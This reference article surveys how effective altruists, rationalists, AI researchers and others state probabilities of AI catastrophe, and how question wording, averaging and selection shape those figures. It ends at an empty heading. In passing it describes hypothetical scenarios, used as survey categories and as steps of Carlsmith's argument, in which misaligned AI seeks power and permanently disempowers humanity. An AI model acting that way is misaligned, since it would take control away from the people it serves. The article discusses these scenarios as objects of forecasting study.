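# Effective altruist and rationalist community membership and stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

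## The two communities and what a stated probability of doom measures

Effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community are overlapping movements that took shape in the late 2000s, mostly in Oxford, in the San Francisco Bay Area and on blogs. Many of their members think that advanced artificial intelligence could end human civilisation or permanently ruin it. The probabilities they give for this are usually higher than those given by outsiders with comparable knowledge. A person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is commonly called their p(doom). An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a world in which people survive but never again control what happens to them.

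The rationalists took up AI before the effective altruists did. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and its early work was on how to design a "friendly" AI. In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement. Yudkowsky's essays from that blog, known as the Sequences, became the founding texts of a new forum, LessWrong, in February 2009. In them he urges readers to hold beliefs as probabilities and to revise them by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Scott Alexander, a LessWrong contributor, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 (its successor, Astral Codex Ten, dates from 2021), and much of the discussion moved there. Concern about AI therefore predates the community, and it has since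 grown. In 2023 the organiser of a census of LessWrong readers asked whether it had been good for the world that the site had become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The average answer was 6.7 out of 10.

Effective altruism began with charitable giving. In 2009 Toby Ord, Bernadette Young and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can at Oxford, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and the two groups set up an umbrella organisation and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. Early members focused mostly on global poverty. The movement turned to AI partly because it compared causes by their scale, their tractability and how many people already worked on them, and partly because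 of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Another influence was the Future of Humanity Institute, which shared premises with the Centre for Effective Altruism. At this Oxford research centre, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues, including Ord, studied risks to the whole human species.

In 2015, effective altruists clearly rated global health and poverty highest among causes in their community survey. By 2024, AI risk had drawn level. About 70% of respondents rated each cause a top or near-top priority, while 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health. These ratings don't measure p(doom). Someone can have quite a low p(doom) and still rank AI first, because even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by eight billion people, is 80 million expected deaths.

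The 2023 LessWrong census gives a rough idea of the overlap between the two communities. Of the 542 people who answered whether they considered themselves effective altruists, 28.2% chose "yes", 34.7% chose "sorta" and 37.1% chose "no". The overlap is therefore a little over a quarter, or a little under two thirds if "sorta" counts. On a separate seven-point item headed "Effective Altruist", only 7% gave themselves the top score. These figures are for the share of LessWrong respondents who identify with EA, and the share of effective altruists who identify as rationalists could be quite different.

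### Who counts as a member

Neither community keeps a membership list. Giving What We Can lists the people who have signed its pledge, but many people who call themselves effective altruists have never signed. Anyone comparing members with outsiders therefore has to use a proxy for membership, which could be self-description, attendance at meetups, reading, employer or source of funding.

Self-description is the easiest measure of membership to collect and the least strict. The *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) was open to people who post on the site, people who only lurk, people who hardly read it but follow other rationalist blogs, and fans of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Of the respondents, 22.6% had never registered an account. Attendance is a much stricter measure. In the same census, 60.1% had never been to a LessWrong meetup and 14.1% went regularly, so a researcher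 who defined rationalists by meetup attendance would exclude most of the respondents.

Suppose a machine-learning engineer has read most of the Sequences, reads Astral Codex Ten every week, has never been to a meetup, and ticks "sorta" when a form offers that answer to a question about identifying with the community. The engineer works in an ordinary university laboratory on a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. This person is a member if the criterion is reading or funding, but an outsider if it is attendance or employer. If the criterion is self-description, the classification depends on how the analyst codes "sorta".

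Errors of this kind bias the measured gap in predictable directions. If members average 20% and true outsiders 5%, the true gap is 15 percentage points. But if a fifth of the people classified as outsiders are really members with typical members' views, the "outsider" average rises to 8% and the measured gap shrinks to 12 points. A narrow definition of membership tends to reduce the measured gap in this way.

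Sorting by employer has a worse problem. People take jobs at AI safety organisations partly because they already believe AI is dangerous, so an analyst who sorts by employer is partly sorting by p(doom) itself. A gap would then appear even if the community had never changed anyone's mind. This problem affects meetup attendance less, although alarm about AI is also a reason to attend. Sorting by funding source has a different problem, because researchers take grants from people they disagree with.

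### How p(doom) questions differ

The September 2026 Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains p(doom) to general readers as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. It reports that some people use doom to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It puts Elon Musk's p(doom) at around 20%, but gives no deadline and does not define the event. Figures usually circulate in this form, which leaves at least four things unspecified.

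A stated probability of doom depends partly on which event it refers to. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. How much lower it should be depends on how likely one thinks humans are to survive in a permanently diminished state, and people who agree that AI will take control can disagree a lot about that.

Questions also differ in which causes of catastrophe they cover. Axios describes two broad paths, in which people use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. A question about AI catastrophe in general covers both, but a question about loss of control excludes cases such as a terrorist making a pathogen with the help of a model that follows instructions.

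Then there are the deadline and the condition, which interact. Some questions concern the period up to a given year and others have no end date. Some begin with "if advanced AI is built", and others leave the respondent to allow for the chance that it never is. The two forms are related by a simple product:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(advanced AI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given such AI)

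This treats the chance of an AI catastrophe without advanced AI as negligible. For the first factor one could borrow a figure from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Now take an invented person who accepts that forecast and who thinks that, once such machines exist, there is a 12% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and a further 8% through misuse. In half of each case, this person thinks, everybody dies. Assume too that any catastrophe follows soon after the machines arrive. The person's answers would be these:

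| Wording of the question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from any AI cause, given advanced AI | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given advanced AI | 12% |
| Extinction from any AI cause, given advanced AI | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe from any AI cause by 2047, unconditional | 10% |
| Extinction from loss of control by 2047, unconditional | 3% |

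The beliefs are the same in every row, but the stated probability falls from 20% to 3% depending on the question. If a community member answered the question in the top row and an outsider answered the one in the bottom row, their answers could differ by a factor of almost seven even if they agreed completely. Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive can also look like different expectations about how dangerous it will be. Someone who gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by the deadline, but otherwise shares the beliefs of the person in the table, would answer 2% where that person answers 10%.

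The wording of a question can change the answers even when the event is much the same. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to give either probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. The estimated date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Questions about automating all tasks and automating all occupations produced dates about 70 years apart, although the two events sound nearly identical. The researchers don't know why, but they mention several differences between the questions that might explain the gap. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

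These results make it unlikely that respondents have a precise p(doom) in mind before they are asked. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure of 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such estimates is making a wild guess and reporting a "gut feeling", according to Axios. That seems about right for most people. The numbers can still be useful for comparing groups, because if two groups answer the same question in the same format and their answers differ by a factor of ten, something must account for the difference. But because they are guesses, a twofold difference between answers to different questions is weak evidence of anything.

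### How averages treat skewed answers

Answers to p(doom) questions tend to be very skewed, with many near zero and a few near certainty, so the choice of average matters as much as the question's wording. For example, the five invented answers 0.1%, 1%, 4%, 5% and 50% have a median of 4% and a mean of about 12%.

The median is the middle answer, 4%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 60.1 ÷ 5, or about 12%. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together. Here the product is 0.1 × 1 × 4 × 5 × 50 = 100, and its fifth root is about 2.5%. (Some forecasters prefer to average the odds, p/(1 − p), in this multiplicative way and convert back, which gives 2.9%.)

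Each average responds differently to extreme answers. If the most worried person moves from 50% to 90%, the mean rises from 12% to 20%, the median doesn't change and the geometric mean rises slightly to 2.8%. If the least worried person moves from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the mean and the median barely change, but the geometric mean drops to about 0.6%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, so analysts who use it must drop zeros or replace them with a small number, and the result depends on the number they choose.

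Means therefore give a lot of weight to a worried minority, and geometric means give a lot of weight to people who state very small probabilities. The median is less sensitive to both, which makes it the safest single figure for comparing groups, although it hides how divided each group is. Comparing one group's mean with another group's median is close to meaningless, because even for the five people above, the mean and median differ by a factor of three.

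### Size, cause and truth

Arguments about members' p(doom)s often conflate how much their estimates differ from other people's, why they differ, and whose are closer to the truth. Evidence on one of these questions may not answer the others.

The size of a disagreement between two stated probabilities can reasonably be measured in percentage points or in odds. Estimates of 20% and 40% differ by 20 percentage points, while estimates of 0.1% and 3% differ by only 2.9. The difference in points shows how much two people disagree about expected harm. But Bayes' theorem works on odds, and moving someone from 0.1% to 3% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 31, while moving someone from 20% to 40% takes evidence that multiplies them by less than three. Measured in odds, the pair with the smaller probabilities disagree far more.

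The cause of the gap between members' and outsiders' estimates doesn't settle who is right. Even if the whole gap were a selection effect, produced by who joins, stays or answers rather than by what the group does to its members, members could be right, since people who notice a danger early have good reason to seek each other out. Members might instead have reached their numbers by working through careful arguments that most outsiders have never read, but those arguments could share a bad premise. An explanation based on friendship, status and influential founders can weaken the case for treating members' agreement as independent confirmation, but it can't show that 20% is too high.

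The actual risk is the hardest thing to establish, because nobody can score these forecasts in the usual way. If a catastrophe happens, there may be no one left to score them. If the deadline passes safely, that is only weak evidence about who was right. Someone who said 20% gave survival a probability of 80%, and someone who said 1% gave it 99%, so survival favours the second person by a factor of only 99/80, or about 1.24.

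This is why it matters so much to find outsiders with similar expertise, which could mean skill in machine learning, a good forecasting record, or long study of AI risk. Grace and colleagues selected for machine-learning skill by inviting people who had published at six leading venues. They caution that these people are experts in AI research but may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape how AI develops.

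In 2022, superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their excellent record on short-range questions, took part in a tournament on existential risks alongside domain experts, who were chosen for their knowledge of a subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* described the two groups as having distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. It is an open question whether superforecasters' accuracy over months carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

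If the arguments for AI risk are sound, long study of the subject would be the most relevant qualification, but it is also the hardest to find outside the two communities. Few people spend years on the subject unless they already suspect the risk is real. Those who do spend years on it will probably read LessWrong, meet effective altruists at work or apply to the same funders, so they would count as insiders by at least one measure of membership.

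## Surveys taken inside the communities

The newest survey of insiders, from February 2026, went to people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 attendees let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people, or 15%, said 70% or more, which helps pull the mean well above the median.

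The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers aren't strictly p(doom) estimates. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to cause and put most of the probability on knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, though. The organisers also asked for the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a 50% chance of existing, defining it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045. Someone who gives AGI even odds by 2045 presumably thinks it very likely by 2100, so the extinction answers should be close to what the same people would say if told to assume AGI.

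Timelines also explain little of the disagreement about risk. People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation.

Some of the rest comes from how attendees interpreted the word "disempowerment". One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, which excludes a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares those values. Anyone who read the word broadly may have given a number well above their probability of existential catastrophe.

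### The dispute over who attended the Summit

A commenter on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, objected that the organisers had heavily favoured one cluster of views. The commenter named it after Constellation, an AI safety workspace in Berkeley, and Trajan House, an effective altruist office in Oxford, and guessed that it represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. According to the commenter, the organisers chose guests partly because they already agreed with the cluster, gave them memos by some of its most central members, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

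The organiser who replied accepted that the guest list leaned that way and thought this fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser didn't have full data on this.

The complaint about the guest list seems to merit more weight here than the complaint about the memos. The memos argued for more attention to people using AI to seize power, so they could have swayed answers about where money and effort should go, but they seem unlikely to have changed the 25% median much. The guest list could have moved the median in either direction. Another commenter listed groups with a different outlook, among them MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. More guests from MIRI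 or the pause campaign would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. An attendee thought about half of the groups on the list were decently represented.

Another commenter said that selection begins long before anyone sends an invitation. People who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and people who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and don't go to summits on existential security. This selection pushes the estimates up, and inviting a wider range of AI safety leaders wouldn't remove it. The organisers made a similar point, and noted that publishing only the answers of people who consented adds further selection.

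### Two surveys of professionals from 2021

Two earlier surveys of people who worked on AI risk came out within weeks of each other in 2021, and their results differ widely. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Rob Bensinger (2021), who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people and got 44 replies. The recipients were MIRI researchers, people at the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, and some people who had recently left OpenAI.

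In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the research question, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in the misalignment question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answers were 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

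For the research question, Bensinger wanted respondents to compare our future with that of a nearly identical world that made a huge effort on safety. His example was ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years of subjective time before anyone builds AGI. Someone who expects disaster because companies will ignore the safety research, or because the problem has no solution, should therefore give a low answer to this question and a high one to the misalignment question. One respondent gave 20% and 90%, reasoning that enough technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

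*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of a similar population. The survey went to 135 researchers, some at a dozen organisations and some independent, and 75 replied. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the median probability of an AI-related catastrophe as about 10%, or 5% within the next 50 years, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. A member of the survey team gave the mean as 23%, or 12% for the next 50 years.

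This survey covered a broader event than Bensinger's misalignment question. The team defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes deliberate misuse, wars that AI makes possible, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently short of their potential. The median was 10%, a third of Bensinger's 30%, even though a broader event should get a higher probability. Alexander described the 10% as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction, which is a much narrower event.

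Matching the events more closely widens the difference. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked people to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among several scenarios. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three in which misaligned AI systems take over or steer the future. Half of 10% is 5%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's survey. The 5% is only a rough figure because medians don't multiply exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

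### Why similar researchers gave different numbers

The most obvious possible explanation is the share of respondents from MIRI, whose researchers are known for pessimism. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked there, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. Bensinger reported in a reply under his post *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021) that the five had a median of 70% and a mean of 80% on the misalignment question. Respondents who named another employer had a median of 26% and a mean of about 28%.

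The five MIRI respondents account for some of the difference between the two surveys, but they can't account for most of it. Removing them from the whole sample lowers the mean from 40% to about 35%. Also removing the 17 people who named no employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, leaves a median of 26%. That is still more than twice the other survey's 10%, even though it is for a narrower event.

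Wording probably had a larger effect. A member of the Carlier team said that "existential catastrophe" and a drastic loss of value are supposed to mean basically the same thing, but that the loss of value sounds more likely. Comments from Bensinger's respondents support this. One complained that the phrase could describe a great future, far better than the present, that could have been drastically better still. Another answered 50% to the misalignment question but thought the most plausible narrow reading would lower that to about 15%. A third answered 56% but said their answer would be 38% if they read the question literally.

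The answer formats also differed. Bensinger left a blank for a number, while the other team offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger suspected that such a list makes small answers seem more normal. That seems plausible, given how much question format changed the forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected, but nobody has tried both versions on the same people.

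Bensinger had recently argued on the EA Forum against an analysis that gave low probabilities to some AI risks, and he warned that respondents who had followed the argument might have anchored on it or wanted to please him. His respondents may also have been a more worried subset of the people he contacted, since 38% answered, compared with 56% for the other survey.

Some participants in the discussion that followed suspected that people were more generally reluctant to sound like prophets of doom in public. One described giving oddly low numbers in conversation with people who might be put off by high ones. This reluctance could explain why Bensinger's results were about the fourth highest of some fifteen estimates in another participant's database, since most of those estimates came from people speaking under their own names. But it doesn't explain the difference between the two surveys,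 because both kept names out of the published results.

None of these explanations looks big enough alone, and the participants who tried to combine them were still puzzled. Researchers in the same small profession, many of them at the same organisations, answered two questions with roughly the same intent nine months apart, and the medians differed by a factor of three. A threefold gap between members and outsiders may therefore be no more than this sort of noise if the two groups answered differently worded questions. For the same reason, the Summit's 25% in 2026, which falls between the 10% from 2020 and the 30% from 2021, is not good evidence of a rise or a fall.

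### What the readers' surveys measure

Most LessWrong readers don't work on AI safety, so the site's censuses reach a wider membership than the professional surveys. For years, though, the census question closest to p(doom) had a heading that contradicted its wording. It asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, but the heading was "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)". An answer of 80% could therefore mean an 80% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe or of suffering one.

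The 2023 median of 65%, from 493 answers, is therefore not a p(doom) and may not even be a probability of disaster. For the 2024 census, the organiser reversed the question so that a higher number meant more danger. The 236 answers had a median of 30% and a mean of 39%, and the middle half ran from 10% to about 65%.

The corrected question used in 2024 helps with interpreting the 2023 answers. If everyone in 2023 followed the wording, the median implied chance of catastrophe was 35% (100% minus 65%), with a mean of 42% and a middle half from 20% to 70%. These figures are close enough to the 2024 results to suggest that most people in 2023 answered the question as worded. The 2024 sample was half the size, however, so the match could be partly luck.

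Even the repaired question doesn't measure p(doom), and the 30% figure could overstate or understate it. The question covers anything that could kill more than seven billion people, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and it counts disasters from which the survivors eventually recover. But it excludes futures in which AI takes permanent control and leaves most people alive, which is a large part of what the Summit's attendees were worried about. The organiser ran another census over the winter of 2025–26, closed it in January, and planned to publish an analysis later that month.

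The Astral Codex Ten survey has far more respondents. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975, of whom about 5,500 agreed to let Alexander release their answers publicly. About 700 respondents identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, about 2,400 did not, and the rest chose "sorta". About 650 identified as effective altruists, about 3,000 did not, and the rest again chose "sorta".

This sample is well suited to comparing members with non-members because both groups are large and everyone sees the same questions in the same weeks. But Alexander's commentary on the results does not break down views on AI risk by identity. The organiser of the LessWrong censuses also published the answers about identity and the answers about catastrophe as separate totals. A cross-tabulation would be needed to show whether readers who call themselves effective altruists are more worried about AI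 than other readers of the same blog.

Such a comparison would probably still understate the gap, because people who answer "no" to both identity questions read Scott Alexander and have probably met the main arguments about AI many times. It also isn't safe to treat the LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten surveys as independent sources. In *2022 Survey Results*, the write-up of that year's LessWrong census, 88 respondents, or nearly half, said they had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey.

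### Effective altruists' priorities and forum polls

The large surveys of effective altruists as a whole mostly concern priorities. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* broke down answers to the EA Survey, the movement's regular questionnaire, by how involved respondents were. AI risk and biosecurity had the strongest support in two groups: more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations, and more than 800 doing "direct work".

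One can't infer respondents' probability of catastrophe from their views on how to allocate resources. The Summit's attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment, but leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, averaging −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. The resource question was about where additional effort should go, and one attendee explained that their answers focused mainly on which problems seemed most neglected.

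Polls on the EA Forum sometimes ask for probabilities, but they reach only people who open the thread. Bensinger's post *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* included boxes where readers could enter their own probabilities and their guesses about the survey respondents' answers. One reader put the research question at about 4% and expected the professionals to have a median of 6% and a mean of 14%, but the actual figures were 20% and 30%.

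That reader knew the field well but still underestimated how worried its professionals would say they were. Bensinger had instead overestimated their concern. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the research question. Among the respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy research, 11 of 19 (58%) did. People inside these communities evidently don't have an accurate picture of what the others think, so an insider's impression of "what everyone in AI safety believes" is fairly weak evidence.

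### Stating a probability whole and building it from steps

In October 2022, 42 people filled in a questionnaire on AI risk, and 37 of them let its author publish their answers. About 62% had found it through Astral Codex Ten, 22% through the EA Forum and 16% through LessWrong. On average, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 42%, assuming someone invents the AI in question. The average was 52% among the 11 people the author counted as experts, although only four had called themselves experts without qualification.

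The same respondents also gave a probability for each step of an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in 2021. Roughly, the steps are that advanced AI able to plan and act becomes feasible; people have strong incentives to build it; aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways; this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control; and the loss is an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain. The result was 22% for all respondents and 29% for the experts, a little over half of their direct estimates.

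The author suggested three possible reasons for the drop. People often give a different answer when asked about many small steps than when asked about the whole. The choice of average also matters, since the geometric mean of the direct answers is much closer to 22% than the ordinary mean is. Finally, Carlsmith's argument might leave out some of the ways respondents expected a catastrophe to happen.

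There is some evidence for that last explanation in the respondents' other answers. They thought that if a catastrophe occurred, there was a 43% chance that an AI would have caused it while under control and doing exactly what someone had told it to do, such as designing a deadly virus. The chance that the AI would be out of control was 56%. Carlsmith's argument concerns only AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. If one keeps only the out-of-control share of the direct estimate, 42% × 56% is about 24%, which is almost the same as the 22% from the steps. For the experts the calculation gives 52% × 73%, or about 38%, so in their case a fair amount of the drop from 52% to 29% is left over. (Multiplying averages in this way is only approximate, and some respondents counted the same catastrophe under both headings.)

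On this reading, most respondents' answers were consistent, because the first question was about AI catastrophe broadly and the second was only about loss of control. The questions may also have differed in their conditions. Carlsmith's first step is the probability that such AI becomes feasible at all, and including it in the product gives a lower figure than assuming the AI will be invented.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps also makes the total very sensitive to small changes in each one. With six equally likely steps, each needs a probability of about 87% to give a total of 42%, and about 78% to give 22%. Few people could say confidently whether a claim about future AI deserves 78% or 87%. People who forget, at the fifth step, to assume that the first four have already happened will tend to set its probability too low, and such errors compound, so the lower total isn't necessarily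 the more careful estimate.

*Dissolving AI Risk*, by Bates, examines what happens when people are unsure about the numbers that go into a model of this kind. Suppose an argument has two steps, and someone thinks the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The product is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The mean is 25%, but the median is 9%, and there is a three in four chance that the risk is below 10%. With more steps, the gap between the mean and the median can widen. This person could honestly report either 25% or 9%, depending on whether they think of the average or a typical case.

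The experts and non-experts in the October 2022 survey mostly agreed about the steps of the argument. They disagreed about whether misaligned systems that had begun to seek power in damaging ways would go on to disempower all of humanity. The experts in the published data put the probability at about 64%, considerably higher than the non-experts did. They also expected it to happen much faster, with a median estimate of one year compared with six and a half. The experts were self-described, and there were only 11 of them, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but they suggest where to look for disagreement between people who accept the same general argument.

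### How far members disagree

The table puts the main figures side by side.

| Survey | Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| 2024 LessWrong census | Catastrophe killing over 90% of people by 2100, any cause | 236 | 30% | 39% |
| October 2022 community survey | AI catastrophe, given that the AI is invented | 37 | not published | 42% |
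| Bensinger, misalignment question | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| Bensinger, research question | The same loss because of too little technical safety research | 44 | 20% | 30% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | Existential catastrophe due to AI, no deadline | 75 | 10% | 23% |

Individual answers varied widely, although the averages, apart from the 10%, look fairly similar. The answers that Alexander reported ranged from 0.1% to 100%. In Bensinger's survey, one person put the misalignment question at 2% and another at 96%. Measured in odds, those two answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which is a far larger gap than the one between the average member and someone who says 1%.

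They also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked people to assume that one had occurred and estimate the probability of different causes. The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each of five well-known scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", but individual answers varied widely. For each scenario at least one person gave 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of them. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty one has about a fair die).

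People who disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe can still give similar overall probabilities. This agreement could be somewhat reassuring, since the case for worry then doesn't depend on any one scenario. It could equally mean that many of them felt sure of the danger before they had settled on a reason for it. Surveys that record only the final probabilities don't show which explanation is right.

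Small samples and missing replies also make the averages less reliable. About 22 of Bensinger's 44 respondents put the misalignment question at 30% or higher, but another 73 people never answered. Among all 117 people he wrote to, the share at 30% or higher could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the 73 would have answered that high, to 81%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey can't rule out much of the range between them.

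The median estimate among the 75 people who replied to the 2020 survey was 10%, so at least 38 of them put the risk at about 10% or more. That is at least 28% of the 135 researchers on the mailing list, even if all 60 who didn't reply thought the danger was negligible.

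## Surveys of AI researchers and the public outside the communities

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, and its subtitle sums up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and other researchers still use its figures as a benchmark. In November 2026, for instance, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the main extinction question in 2023.

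Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about AI catastrophe. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The second covered only those outcomes caused by human inability to control future advanced AI, and had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The third was the same as the first but limited to outcomes within 100 years, and had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

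The question about extinction from losing control of AI drew higher probabilities than the one about extinction from AI advances in general, which is inconsistent because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round also had medians of 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general one. Naming a specific cause probably makes extinction easier to imagine. Because the gap between 5% and 10% comes from the wording, any comparison of these researchers with community members needs to use the version closest to the question the members answered.

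AI Impacts also asked all respondents a fourth question, which assumed that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist at some point. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. This mean is well below those for the extinction questions, even though the fourth question assumed that very advanced AI would arrive. Respondents may have given the extremely bad outcome a lower probability because they had to divide the total among five outcomes.

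*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in the 2016 survey, and the median was still 5% in 2023. Over the same period, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047. The unchanged median could reflect a settled view, or 5% could simply be the number people choose when they think something is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

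Most of these researchers don't dismiss the arguments that worry members. After reading a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's case that advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. They were also asked how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The only trait they thought less likely than not was taking actions to gain power, which Carlsmith's argument depends on.

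### The dispute over who wrote the questions

In January 2024 many newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. One objection to the survey is that AI Impacts, which chose the questions and their wording, has effective altruist funding.

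Grace answers the point about money in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the survey's money also goes to paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each, to get replies from researchers who would otherwise ignore the invitation. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a funder.

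That is a good reply to a charge of deliberate slanting, but a survey can also be slanted unintentionally. People who take extinction seriously are more likely to put it on a questionnaire, and a respondent who sees it there may feel that it deserves a probability of at least a few per cent. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and it uses several wordings to see how much the answers change. Those checks show whether respondents understood the questions, but not how many would have thought of extinction without a prompt.

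People with ties to the communities were running these surveys before AI Impacts existed. Müller and Bostrom, who both listed the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation, sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They had noticed that some people worried about superintelligent AI while others ignored it or treated it as science fiction, and they wanted to find out how opinion was distributed. The survey was an early attempt to compare experts by intellectual background.

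Reporting groups separately has an advantage over pooling them, because a pooled average depends on how many people from each group reply. If one group averages 20% and another 5%, the pooled average can fall anywhere between them. AI Impacts partly avoids this problem by contacting every author it can reach from a fixed list of conferences and journals, so that the surveyors don't decide who counts as an expert, but its average still depends on who replies.

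### Who answered, and how many were members

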